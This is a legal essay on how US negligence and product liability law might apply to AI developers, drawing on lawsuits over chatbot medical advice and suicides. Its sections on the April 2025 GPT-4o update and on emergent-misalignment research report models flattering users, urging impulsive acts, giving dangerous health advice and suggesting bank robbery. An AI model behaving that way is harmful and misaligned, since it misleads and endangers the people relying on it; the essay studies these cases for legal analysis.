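# What reasonable care could mean for developers of machine-learned systems

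## The basics of negligence, product liability and machine learning

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money for it. Two branches matter most for artificial intelligence. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability covers harm from defective products. Some of its rules are strict, meaning the seller is liable however careful it was, and others are close to negligence. Judges developed both branches around things like cars and bottles, whose features somebody chose. The rules are harder to apply to learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data and feedback, and American courts have only begun to hear cases about them.

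One of those cases is *Winters v. OpenAI*, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Winters alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, urged him to stay "recliner-bound". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs) hours after one such exchange, on 13 July 2025. He survived, and says he lost his job and his home. No court had made findings on these claims when the reports appeared. The case is useful here because Winters pleads the same injury under both branches of the law. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's note on the suit, lists claims for defective design in both strict liability and negligence, and another for failure to warn.

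Other plaintiffs have sued over similar advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a death after ChatGPT allegedly suggested drugs and doses. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a death after ChatGPT allegedly wrote a schedule for tapering off anti-seizure medication.

### Negligence

A plaintiff in negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

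Duty is usually easy to establish when someone is physically hurt. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Manufacturers had a narrower duty until a 1916 New York case, which arose after a wheel of Donald MacPherson's Buick crumbled and threw him out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, so it argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because it had no contract with him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, whose opinion appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, held that a manufacturer that can foresee danger to life and limb from a carelessly made product owes care to the people who will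 use it, and must test the parts it buys. Buick should therefore have inspected the wheel, even though the dissenting judge noted that the same supplier had delivered eighty thousand wheels with no known case of bad wood.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care a court requires of the defendant. A developer (the company that trains a model or decides how to release it) that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even if its system seriously injured someone. Winters therefore has to show that something OpenAI did or failed to do fell below that standard. According to ArentFox Schiff, he alleges that safety disclaimers became rarer over time and that OpenAI had acknowledged unresolved risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" in its system card, the document where a developer describes a model's tests and known hazards. If that is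 right, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the general danger.

Causation has two parts. The first is factual, and it fails if the harm would have happened anyway. If Winters would have spent those days in the recliner without ChatGPT's encouragement, he loses. The second limits how far liability reaches and normally excludes unforeseeable kinds of harm. The medical evidence could matter a good deal, and published accounts of it differ. ArentFox Schiff reports that the treating physicians attributed the embolism to immobility from following the advice, whereas The Next Web reports only that the immobility likely made it worse. A defendant that aggravated an injury generally pays only for the aggravation, if the jury can separate it from the rest of the injury.

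Winters can easily show harm, the last element, because bodily injury is the standard kind of harm in negligence. Courts recognise more limited duties to avoid purely emotional or reputational harm.

The plaintiff must prove all four elements by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that each is more likely than not. A juror who thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the advice caused the embolism should find for Winters on causation, and one who puts the chance at exactly 50 per cent should find for OpenAI. The defendant must prove its own defences, the most common of which is that the plaintiff was also careless. In nearly every state, the plaintiff's carelessness reduces the award, and in most it defeats the claim once the plaintiff's share of the blame reaches or passes about half. A few states still bar a plaintiff who was careless at all.

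The judge decides whether a duty exists, which is a question of law. The jury decides breach, factual causation and the amount of damages, unless the judge concludes that reasonable jurors could only answer one way. Foreseeability is relevant to both the judge's and the jury's questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability for it would be unfair. The great majority of viable tort claims settle before reaching a jury, which is one reason the law on a new technology develops slowly.

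### Product liability and the three kinds of defect

Someone hurt by a manufactured product will find negligence hard to prove, because any evidence of carelessness is inside the factory. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California decided the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who suffered a deep cut when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand. Her lawyers conceded that they could not show any specific careless act by the bottler. The court upheld her verdict, allowing the jury to infer negligence from the accident itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted the court to openly make manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even without negligence.

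In the 1960s the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, put a version of Traynor's idea into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law for courts to use. Under that section, the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product is liable even if the seller took all possible care. Most states adopted the rule in some form. Courts then had to decide what "defective" means, and they came up with three answers.

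A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the product's intended design, such as a cracked bottle. Liability for such a defect really is strict, because the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. The plaintiff proves the defect by comparing the unit with the design. To claim a manufacturing defect in the usual way, Winters would have to show that the copy of the model that answered him differed from the one OpenAI meant to run.

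A design defect is a danger that the product's design creates in every unit. A car whose fuel tank sits where a rear collision will rupture it has a design defect even if the factory built it perfectly. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Winters's complaint fits these two categories better. He would argue that the model gave confident medical instructions too readily to everyone, and that OpenAI did too little to tell people not to rely on them.

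Design and warning claims drifted back towards negligence. A court can compare a cracked bottle with a sound one, but when the complaint is about the design, every unit is the same, so the court has to compare the product with one the manufacturer did not make. The court or jury must then ask whether that alternative was feasible, how many injuries it would have prevented, and how much more expensive or less useful it would have been. A careful engineer would have asked the same questions when designing the product. Many courts have the jury weigh risk against utility, while others ask, wholly or partly, what safety an ordinary consumer would expect. With hindsight, one can always write a warning that would have prevented the accident, so courts ask whether the warning was reasonable given the risks the seller could foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability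 as a mix of standards, some strict and some much like negligence, in proportions that differ from state to state.

Negligence and product liability still differ in focus. Mark Geistfeld, a torts professor at New York University, said in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a podcast interview, that the jury looks at the provider's conduct in negligence and at the product's performance in product liability. A plaintiff claiming a design defect need not identify the employee or meeting responsible for it. But product liability requires a product, and courts have not settled whether software counts as one.

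### Restatements, state law and the Institute's AI project

Each U.S. state has its own tort law, made mostly by judges case by case and sometimes changed by the legislature. The differences can decide a lawsuit. States have diverged, for instance, on whether gun manufacturers can be liable for mass shootings. Winters is from Florida and relies partly on a recent California statute, so his lawyers and OpenAI's may well argue about which state's law applies.

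The American Law Institute writes Restatements to make the common law more manageable. Liu (2024) recounts the early complaint that American law's two chief defects were uncertainty and needless complexity, and that the uncertainty came mainly from lawyers' disagreement about the basic principles of the common law. The Institute responded by writing those principles down. It phrases a Restatement as a judge would announce the law and addresses it mainly to courts (American Law Institute, 2025). A Restatement has no legal force of its own. State courts can adopt a section, adopt part of it or ignore it, and they have done all three with the rules on product defects. The part of the Restatement (Third) of Torts that covers products dates from the 1990s, and Geistfeld points out that its drafters deliberately left software for courts to address in later cases.

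In October 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on AI. It chose the form called Principles, which is meant mainly for legislatures, agencies and private bodies but also for courts when an area is too new to have much law to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Geistfeld leads the drafting as Reporter, together with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. The advisers listed on the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page include judges, professors, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, companies whose liability the document would describe.

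The American Law Institute's AI project is at an early stage. In May 2026 Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the first set of materials was nearly ready for the advisers and that the whole project would take "easily a decade". The Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no draft from the project among those that members voted on that month. The latest step on the project's calendar is an advisers' meeting on 30 October 2026 to discuss a Preliminary Draft, which is the first type of draft in the Institute's *Project Life Cycle* and is not public. The Institute's Council and then its members must approve a text before it becomes the Institute's position. Members vote at an annual meeting in May, so no part of the project can be approved before May 2027. Geistfeld expects courts to cite drafts sooner than that, but the Institute asks people in its *Publications FAQ* not to cite the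 early ones.

### How developers train a model

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. For a chatbot, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next piece of text. The function contains adjustable values called weights, often billions of them. Training is the process of setting these weights.

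The developer first collects data. For the general-purpose systems known as foundation models, this includes much of the text on the internet, with sound medical advice and bad medical advice both in it. The developer then picks an objective, which is a formula that scores how well the model is doing. The usual one for text rewards predicting the next word. Suppose a passage in the data reads "if the swelling gets worse, call a doctor", and the model, given everything up to "a", assigns a probability of 0.1 to "doctor". The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

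loss = −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3

Had the model assigned 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. A program works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can predict what most of them will do.

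The resulting model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at being an assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. This material includes example answers and feedback. To provide the feedback, people or other models rate alternative answers to the same question, and a method called reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters like warmth and agreement, the model will tend to become warm and agreeable, including with a man who describes his symptoms and hopes to hear that he is doing the right thing.

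The developer then tests the model by running it on batches of questions and counting the bad answers, and may go back and train it again. Tests can cover only a sample of what people will eventually type. Finally, the developer decides how to release the model, including who gets access, what filters apply to the inputs and outputs, and what standing instructions and warnings it comes with. The developer may offer the model to the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or supply it to a deployer, a company that builds it into its own service. Geistfeld observes that control over safety is spread along this chain. Only the developer of the original model chooses its basic training data, while a deployer may be the only one able to monitor how people use it.

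If Winters is right about the facts, at some point in that sequence ChatGPT became likely to advise staying in a recliner, though no OpenAI employee had to write that advice or a rule that called for it. In the Buick case, a person decided to let the wheel go out uninspected. Here the decisions that might be at fault are more remote from the injury: what went into the data, what the raters rewarded, which tests the developer ran, how bad a result it was willing to accept, and how prominent it made the warnings. A negligence claim needs at least one of these decisions to have been careless. A design claim can start from the model's behaviour, but it usually still needs a better design that the developer could have chosen. Nobody designed that particular answer, so it is unclear whose choice a court should judge.

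## Which design choices lie behind learned behaviour

A developer facing a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer might argue that it has no design to defend. The argument is short:

1. A product has a design defect only if some identifiable design choice made it dangerous.
2. Nobody chose the weights that produced this answer.
3. So there is no design for a court to condemn.

The second premise is true. Programmers specify the functions in traditional software by hand, as Ramakrishnan notes, but nobody sets a model's weights that way.

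The argument goes wrong at its first premise. If the premise means that somebody must have chosen the dangerous feature itself, it is false of ordinary products. The engineer who badly placed the car's fuel tank, perhaps to save boot space, did not choose for it to rupture, but the design is still defective. If the premise means only that the developer could have done something differently, it is much closer to the law, but then the second premise doesn't help the developer, who decided many things besides the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that the architecture, the high-level structure that organises the weights, is largely a human choice, and developers also select and create the training data. A dangerous tendency in the weights is also present in every copy of the model, as a design defect must be.

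Legal writers call a more ambitious version of the argument the responsibility gap. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe how a system's autonomy can shield the people behind it, because the more independently it acts, the harder it is to show that anyone intended or foresaw what it did. They propose that courts examine the human choices that shaped the system, using its observable features as proxies for human fault. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The first two proxies are hard to justify, since a model can predict very well without its developer having foreseen anything. The third is more promising, because somebody decided which safeguards to build.

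### The choices developers make

Most of a developer's choices leave a record, if only because a training run needs a list of data files and a program that computes the reward. The evidence linking a choice to later behaviour is much stronger for some choices than for others.

Some of the best evidence concerns data selection. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all the data they used to turn a base model into an assistant. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught the model to push back when a user is wrong. Roughly 250 of those prompts falsely credited someone with an invention, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer supplied in the dataset was that he did not. Tülu 3 also learned to react to the form of the question, and denied that Benjamin Franklin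 invented the lightning rod. The researchers then trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with extra examples about real inventions. These versions made fewer false denials and still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims. Presumably nobody at Ai2 wanted a model that denies true facts, but a dataset that people had assembled produced one. In the experiments in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), altering a small part of the data was also enough to teach a model unwanted traits.

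The training objective and its reward signals can be just as traceable. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company explains why its models had begun to mention goblins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblins. That works out at about 78 times as many goblins per response as in the rest of ChatGPT:

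(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then examined the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Use of these words also spread to conversations where nobody had selected Nerdy. The behaviour was harmless, and the company could identify the reward responsible and remove it.

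Filters and system instructions (standing text that a developer adds to a conversation) operate outside the weights, so their effect is the easiest to demonstrate by running the same prompts with and without them. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the source of the goblins, so it added an instruction against them in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that removes the instruction. Ramakrishnan reports that several developers now use filters or similar safeguards to monitor for strong signs of mental distress in users.

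Other choices don't change the model's tendencies but affect how many people encounter them. The tests a model must pass before release show what the developer looked for and how bad a result it would tolerate. Limits on permitted uses change who is exposed to a bad answer, and usage logs can help estimate how many people are. The release date also affects exposure. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's decision to delay the public release of a powerful model because of its capacity for cyberattacks. Monitoring and rollback determine how long a bad version stays in use, and the developer can usually say when each happened.

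### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nearly all of these choices appear in one incident that OpenAI has described at length. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

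The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal alone counts, the frank answer wins. If the developer adds the thumbs score at half weight, the totals are:

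frank: 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.00

flattering: 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 1.05

Training now makes flattery more likely, although nobody has asked for flattery.

Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no release test measured it, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about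 24 hours.

Anyone hurt by advice from this version could easily identify a design choice to challenge. OpenAI has described the thumbs reward, the missing test and the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts, and the version it restored was evidently a feasible alternative. The company's written standards would also help a plaintiff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models has "an entire section" on avoiding sycophancy.

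Whether OpenAI was careless is a separate question. A reasonable decision can still turn out to be wrong, and the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no retraining run that left out only the thumbs signal, so that signal's share of the effect is uncertain. The dates also rule out some complaints about this update. Winters had his embolism in July 2025, more than ten weeks after the rollback, so the update cannot have produced the advice he received that day.

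### Emergent misalignment

Rewarding what users like produced a model that flattered them, which is not very surprising in hindsight. Misbehaviour is harder to foresee when it seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

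In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then asked every copy 44 test questions and had another model grade the replies for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot in a dataset.

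In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four openly available models. The models gave misaligned replies 17 to 35 per cent of the time after training on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and at most about 0.4 per cent of the time after training on good answers from the same fields.

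The proportion of bad training data strongly affects whether a model becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues varied this proportion in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half the training data, only one of six models became notably misaligned, at 18 per cent. Repairing a model can take little data. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model.

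These experiments count against the "no design choice" argument. Nobody chose the suggestion to rob a bank, but it is easy to trace to the choice of training answers, because those answers were what differed between the misaligned copies and their controls. A developer's better argument is that nobody could have foreseen the result. That argument was strong before 2025, but researchers now know the effect well, and a developer may be able to get specific warning of it. Wang and colleagues found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the test questions still showed no misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicts how its answers to particular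 questions will score afterwards.

These findings may not carry over to commercial products. The researchers deliberately added the bad answers to the training data, and other models had written most of them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

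### Tracing behaviour to training data

In those experiments the researchers knew what they had put in. After an injury, an expert would have to work backwards from the behaviour to the data. The obvious method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight in training:

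influence = −(slope of the behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the example's loss)

The two slopes measure how the behaviour and the loss respond to small changes in the model's weights, and H measures how the training loss curves around the trained weights. In effect, an example scores high if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the behaviour more common.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such scores by actually retraining. Their model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They removed a fifth of the examples, about 1,180, in different ways:

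| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

So the scores are informative. But the model still misbehaved nearly as often without its 1,180 most influential examples, and looking for a single example that caused the misbehaviour would be hopeless. The scores also worked best on the model the researchers had used to compute them, so an expert with access only to a similar model would get a rougher answer.

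Tracing behaviour through internal features has a different weakness, which is that text that activates a feature may not be enough to cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found features related to villainous and manipulative characters. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and weakening one reduced a misaligned model's rate to about 1 per cent. That is good evidence that such features control the behaviour. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and fine-tuned models on what it found. This did not reliably reproduce the misalignment, although fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same documents did.

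*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the apparent links between training examples and behaviour can be odd. One training example taught a model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. By the method's estimate, the same example also pushed the model towards refusing requests about religious and ethnic groups and towards complying with requests about copyright permission. A result like this is worth testing with a retraining experiment, because it proves little on its own.

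Reinforcement learning makes behaviour even harder to trace. Murray and colleagues traced behaviour only to the example answers used in fine-tuning, and they say more research is needed to predict how much later reinforcement learning will strengthen or weaken a pattern. This gap is serious because a reward was the suspected cause in the goblin and GPT-4o cases.

A developer can also make its model's behaviour easier to trace. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to train a model to link its behaviour to the datasets that produced it, and to suppress a chosen dataset's influence without retraining. Leaving this feature out is also a design choice, but the method was only published in March 2026 and is not yet standard practice.

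### How often a model misbehaves, and why it gave one answer

Most of this evidence shows how often a model does something. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so researchers ask it the same question many times and count the bad answers. Suppose version A of a model tells users to ignore chest pain in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, version B does so in 8, and the versions differ only in one reward signal. The developer's choice of version B's signal then added about six bad answers per thousand. But if version B gives that advice to a particular user, nobody can say whether version A would have given it too. This makes causation hard to prove in that user's case, but the reward signal is still a design choice.

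Researchers can occasionally trace a single answer to particular training examples because it fits a narrow pattern. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues traced this to about 220 of 940,000 prompts, which taught the model who its own maker was. Advice to stay in a recliner probably fits no such pattern, since many passages about rest and recovery could have contributed to it.

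A court can condemn an AI system's answer even if nobody can explain it, just as courts judge human errors without explaining the brain. If a driver runs a red light, the jury hears about the speed, the signal and the weather, and decides whether a careful driver would have stopped. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose to judge an AI system by its observable features.

This reply is good but limited, because the driver is the defendant and the driver's lapse is itself the breach, whereas a model's bad answer is at most evidence that its developer was negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks that a clear enough malfunction, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, is by itself strong but not conclusive evidence of negligence. When the answer is less flagrant, a plaintiff will usually do better to challenge the choices that made such answers common than to try to trace the answer's exact origin.

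## When an AI model counts as a product

A plaintiff can challenge a bad training choice as negligence whether or not the law treats the model as a product, but can challenge it as a design defect only if the model is a product. If a court classifies a chatbot as a service, the plaintiff cannot bring strict liability claims and has to prove that the developer was careless.

How much this hurts the plaintiff's case depends on the state. Classifying a model as a product makes fairly little difference where juries weigh a design's risks against its benefits, since that test is close to negligence. But where juries ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, a plaintiff with a product claim can win even if the developer was careful. The classification also affects who pays. Product liability covers every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, as Ramakrishnan notes, so a deployer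 that builds a defective model into its app could be liable even if it made no mistake itself.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would classify AI systems as products, but for now judges have to work from older definitions of "product."

### The arguments for each label

The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It excludes services but includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods.

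A chatbot seems to fit this definition badly because the user never receives the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, sends back text, and can replace the model within a day, as it did with GPT-4o. Using it looks more like consulting an adviser than buying a car. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product.

Developers also argue that a chatbot's output is speech, and courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, gives the example of *Wilson v. Midway Games*, in which a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held in 2002 that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the harm came from its expressive ideas. Character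 Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, has made a broader, constitutional argument that the First Amendment bars tort liability for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a suicide. If that is right, the negligence claim fails along with the product liability claim, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot is a product.

According to Mealey's, in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argued in May that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. But a plaintiff who complains that the model agrees too readily with everybody is complaining about a tendency in the weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next even though different people get different answers.

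The case for treating an AI model as a product rests mostly on the purposes of product liability. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), a California appeal court asked whether the defendant could help make the product safer, whether it might be the only company the injured person could reach with a lawsuit, and whether it could share the cost of compensation with others in the chain of distribution. The developer of a popular chatbot fits all three criteria well, but a hospital more or less does too, and courts still treat medical care as a service. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff adds that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a product. I would not put much weight on that, because businesses also use the word for services, as when banks call mortgages products.

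Ramakrishnan has a different worry, that the product label could mislead jurors. A chatbot's standing instructions are part of its design, and a jury can sensibly ask whether better ones were available. But if the real complaint is that the developer tested too little before release, or that its staff failed to notice misuse afterwards, asking the jury about "an alternative design" addresses it only indirectly. He does not think this objection is decisive.

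### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida issued the leading ruling on chatbots in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports her allegation that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that product liability did not apply to a service or to intangible content.

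Conway refused. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, which leaves room for a better explanation in a later case. She accepted that courts don't usually class ideas and expression as products, but held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She cited a 2022 Florida case in which a trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product on similar grounds.

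Some complaints are easy to classify as being about either the product or expression. A missing age check is a defect in the app, and a fictional character's opinion about death is expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify because the developer's training choices produce it, but users encounter it only as words. Conway's reasoning would treat it as a product defect, but it would treat nearly everything harmful a chatbot says that way, since a chatbot can't say anything without the design that lets it talk. One could say the same of *Mortal Kombat*, whose violent ideas reached players only through the game's design. A better distinction is that people wrote the game's content and the mother objected to that content, whereas Garcia objected to how the company had built and released a system that generates its own.

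Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. On that theory, a developer that supplies a model to another company may also be liable for the finished app.

The ruling has limited authority, and other judges can adopt or ignore it. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury ever found a defect. In July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, according to Rinkerman, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

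### Lyft and the social media cases

*Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) has more authority, at least in Missouri, because it comes from an appeals court. Ramakrishnan reports that the court held that Lyft's app is a product subject to product liability law. The case did not involve AI. A ride-hailing app arranges rides and expresses almost nothing, so the decision helps a chatbot plaintiff answer the "service" objection more than the "speech" one.

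The social media cases are a closer comparison, and the courts disagree in them. Hundreds of plaintiffs claimed that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had designed their platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively. The companies replied that they provided services. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, explain that the plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling, notifications and weak parental controls, and avoided attacking what other users had posted. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, held that some of these features were products or parts of products. The same year, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products under California law, but it let the negligence claims go ahead.

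Much of the disagreement arises because some judges asked whether a whole platform is a product, while others asked about individual features. A platform looks like a place where people talk, but a parental control looks more like a safety device. Ulmer and colleagues expect courts to keep assessing features one by one, which spares plaintiffs from proving that software in general is a product. Chatbot plaintiffs can use this approach for age checks, filters and crisis alerts. A model's tendency to flatter is less obviously a "feature", since nobody can separate it from the rest of the weights.

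A claim can succeed even if the court does not treat the system as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the other California chatbot cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the case doesn't depend entirely on whether the court treats the AI model as a product.

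According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines claim that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have detected the dangerous conversations, stopped them and flagged them for human review. They add that OpenAI already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they can prove this, it will be powerful evidence that the safeguard was feasible. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

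OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Ramakrishnan notes that the company alleged a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on whether ChatGPT caused the death. OpenAI also said that it tests each model before and after release and updates the model based on the results. How much this helps its defence depends partly on the type of claim. Thorough testing is evidence of reasonable care, so it helps against a negligence claim. It helps much less against a claim that ChatGPT was more dangerous than consumers expected, because a careful company can still sell such a product.

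In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the National Law Review. The name reflects the plaintiffs' claims and is not a ruling on them. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, and expects them to join the coordinated cases. The litigation was still under way when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) on 1 December, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

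A federal judge may rule on the question first. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit, while a related state case proceeded. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes him doubting that the state case would resolve the federal one. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. A federal court applying California law has to predict what the state's highest court would decide, so chatbot plaintiffs could face the same split as the social media plaintiffs.

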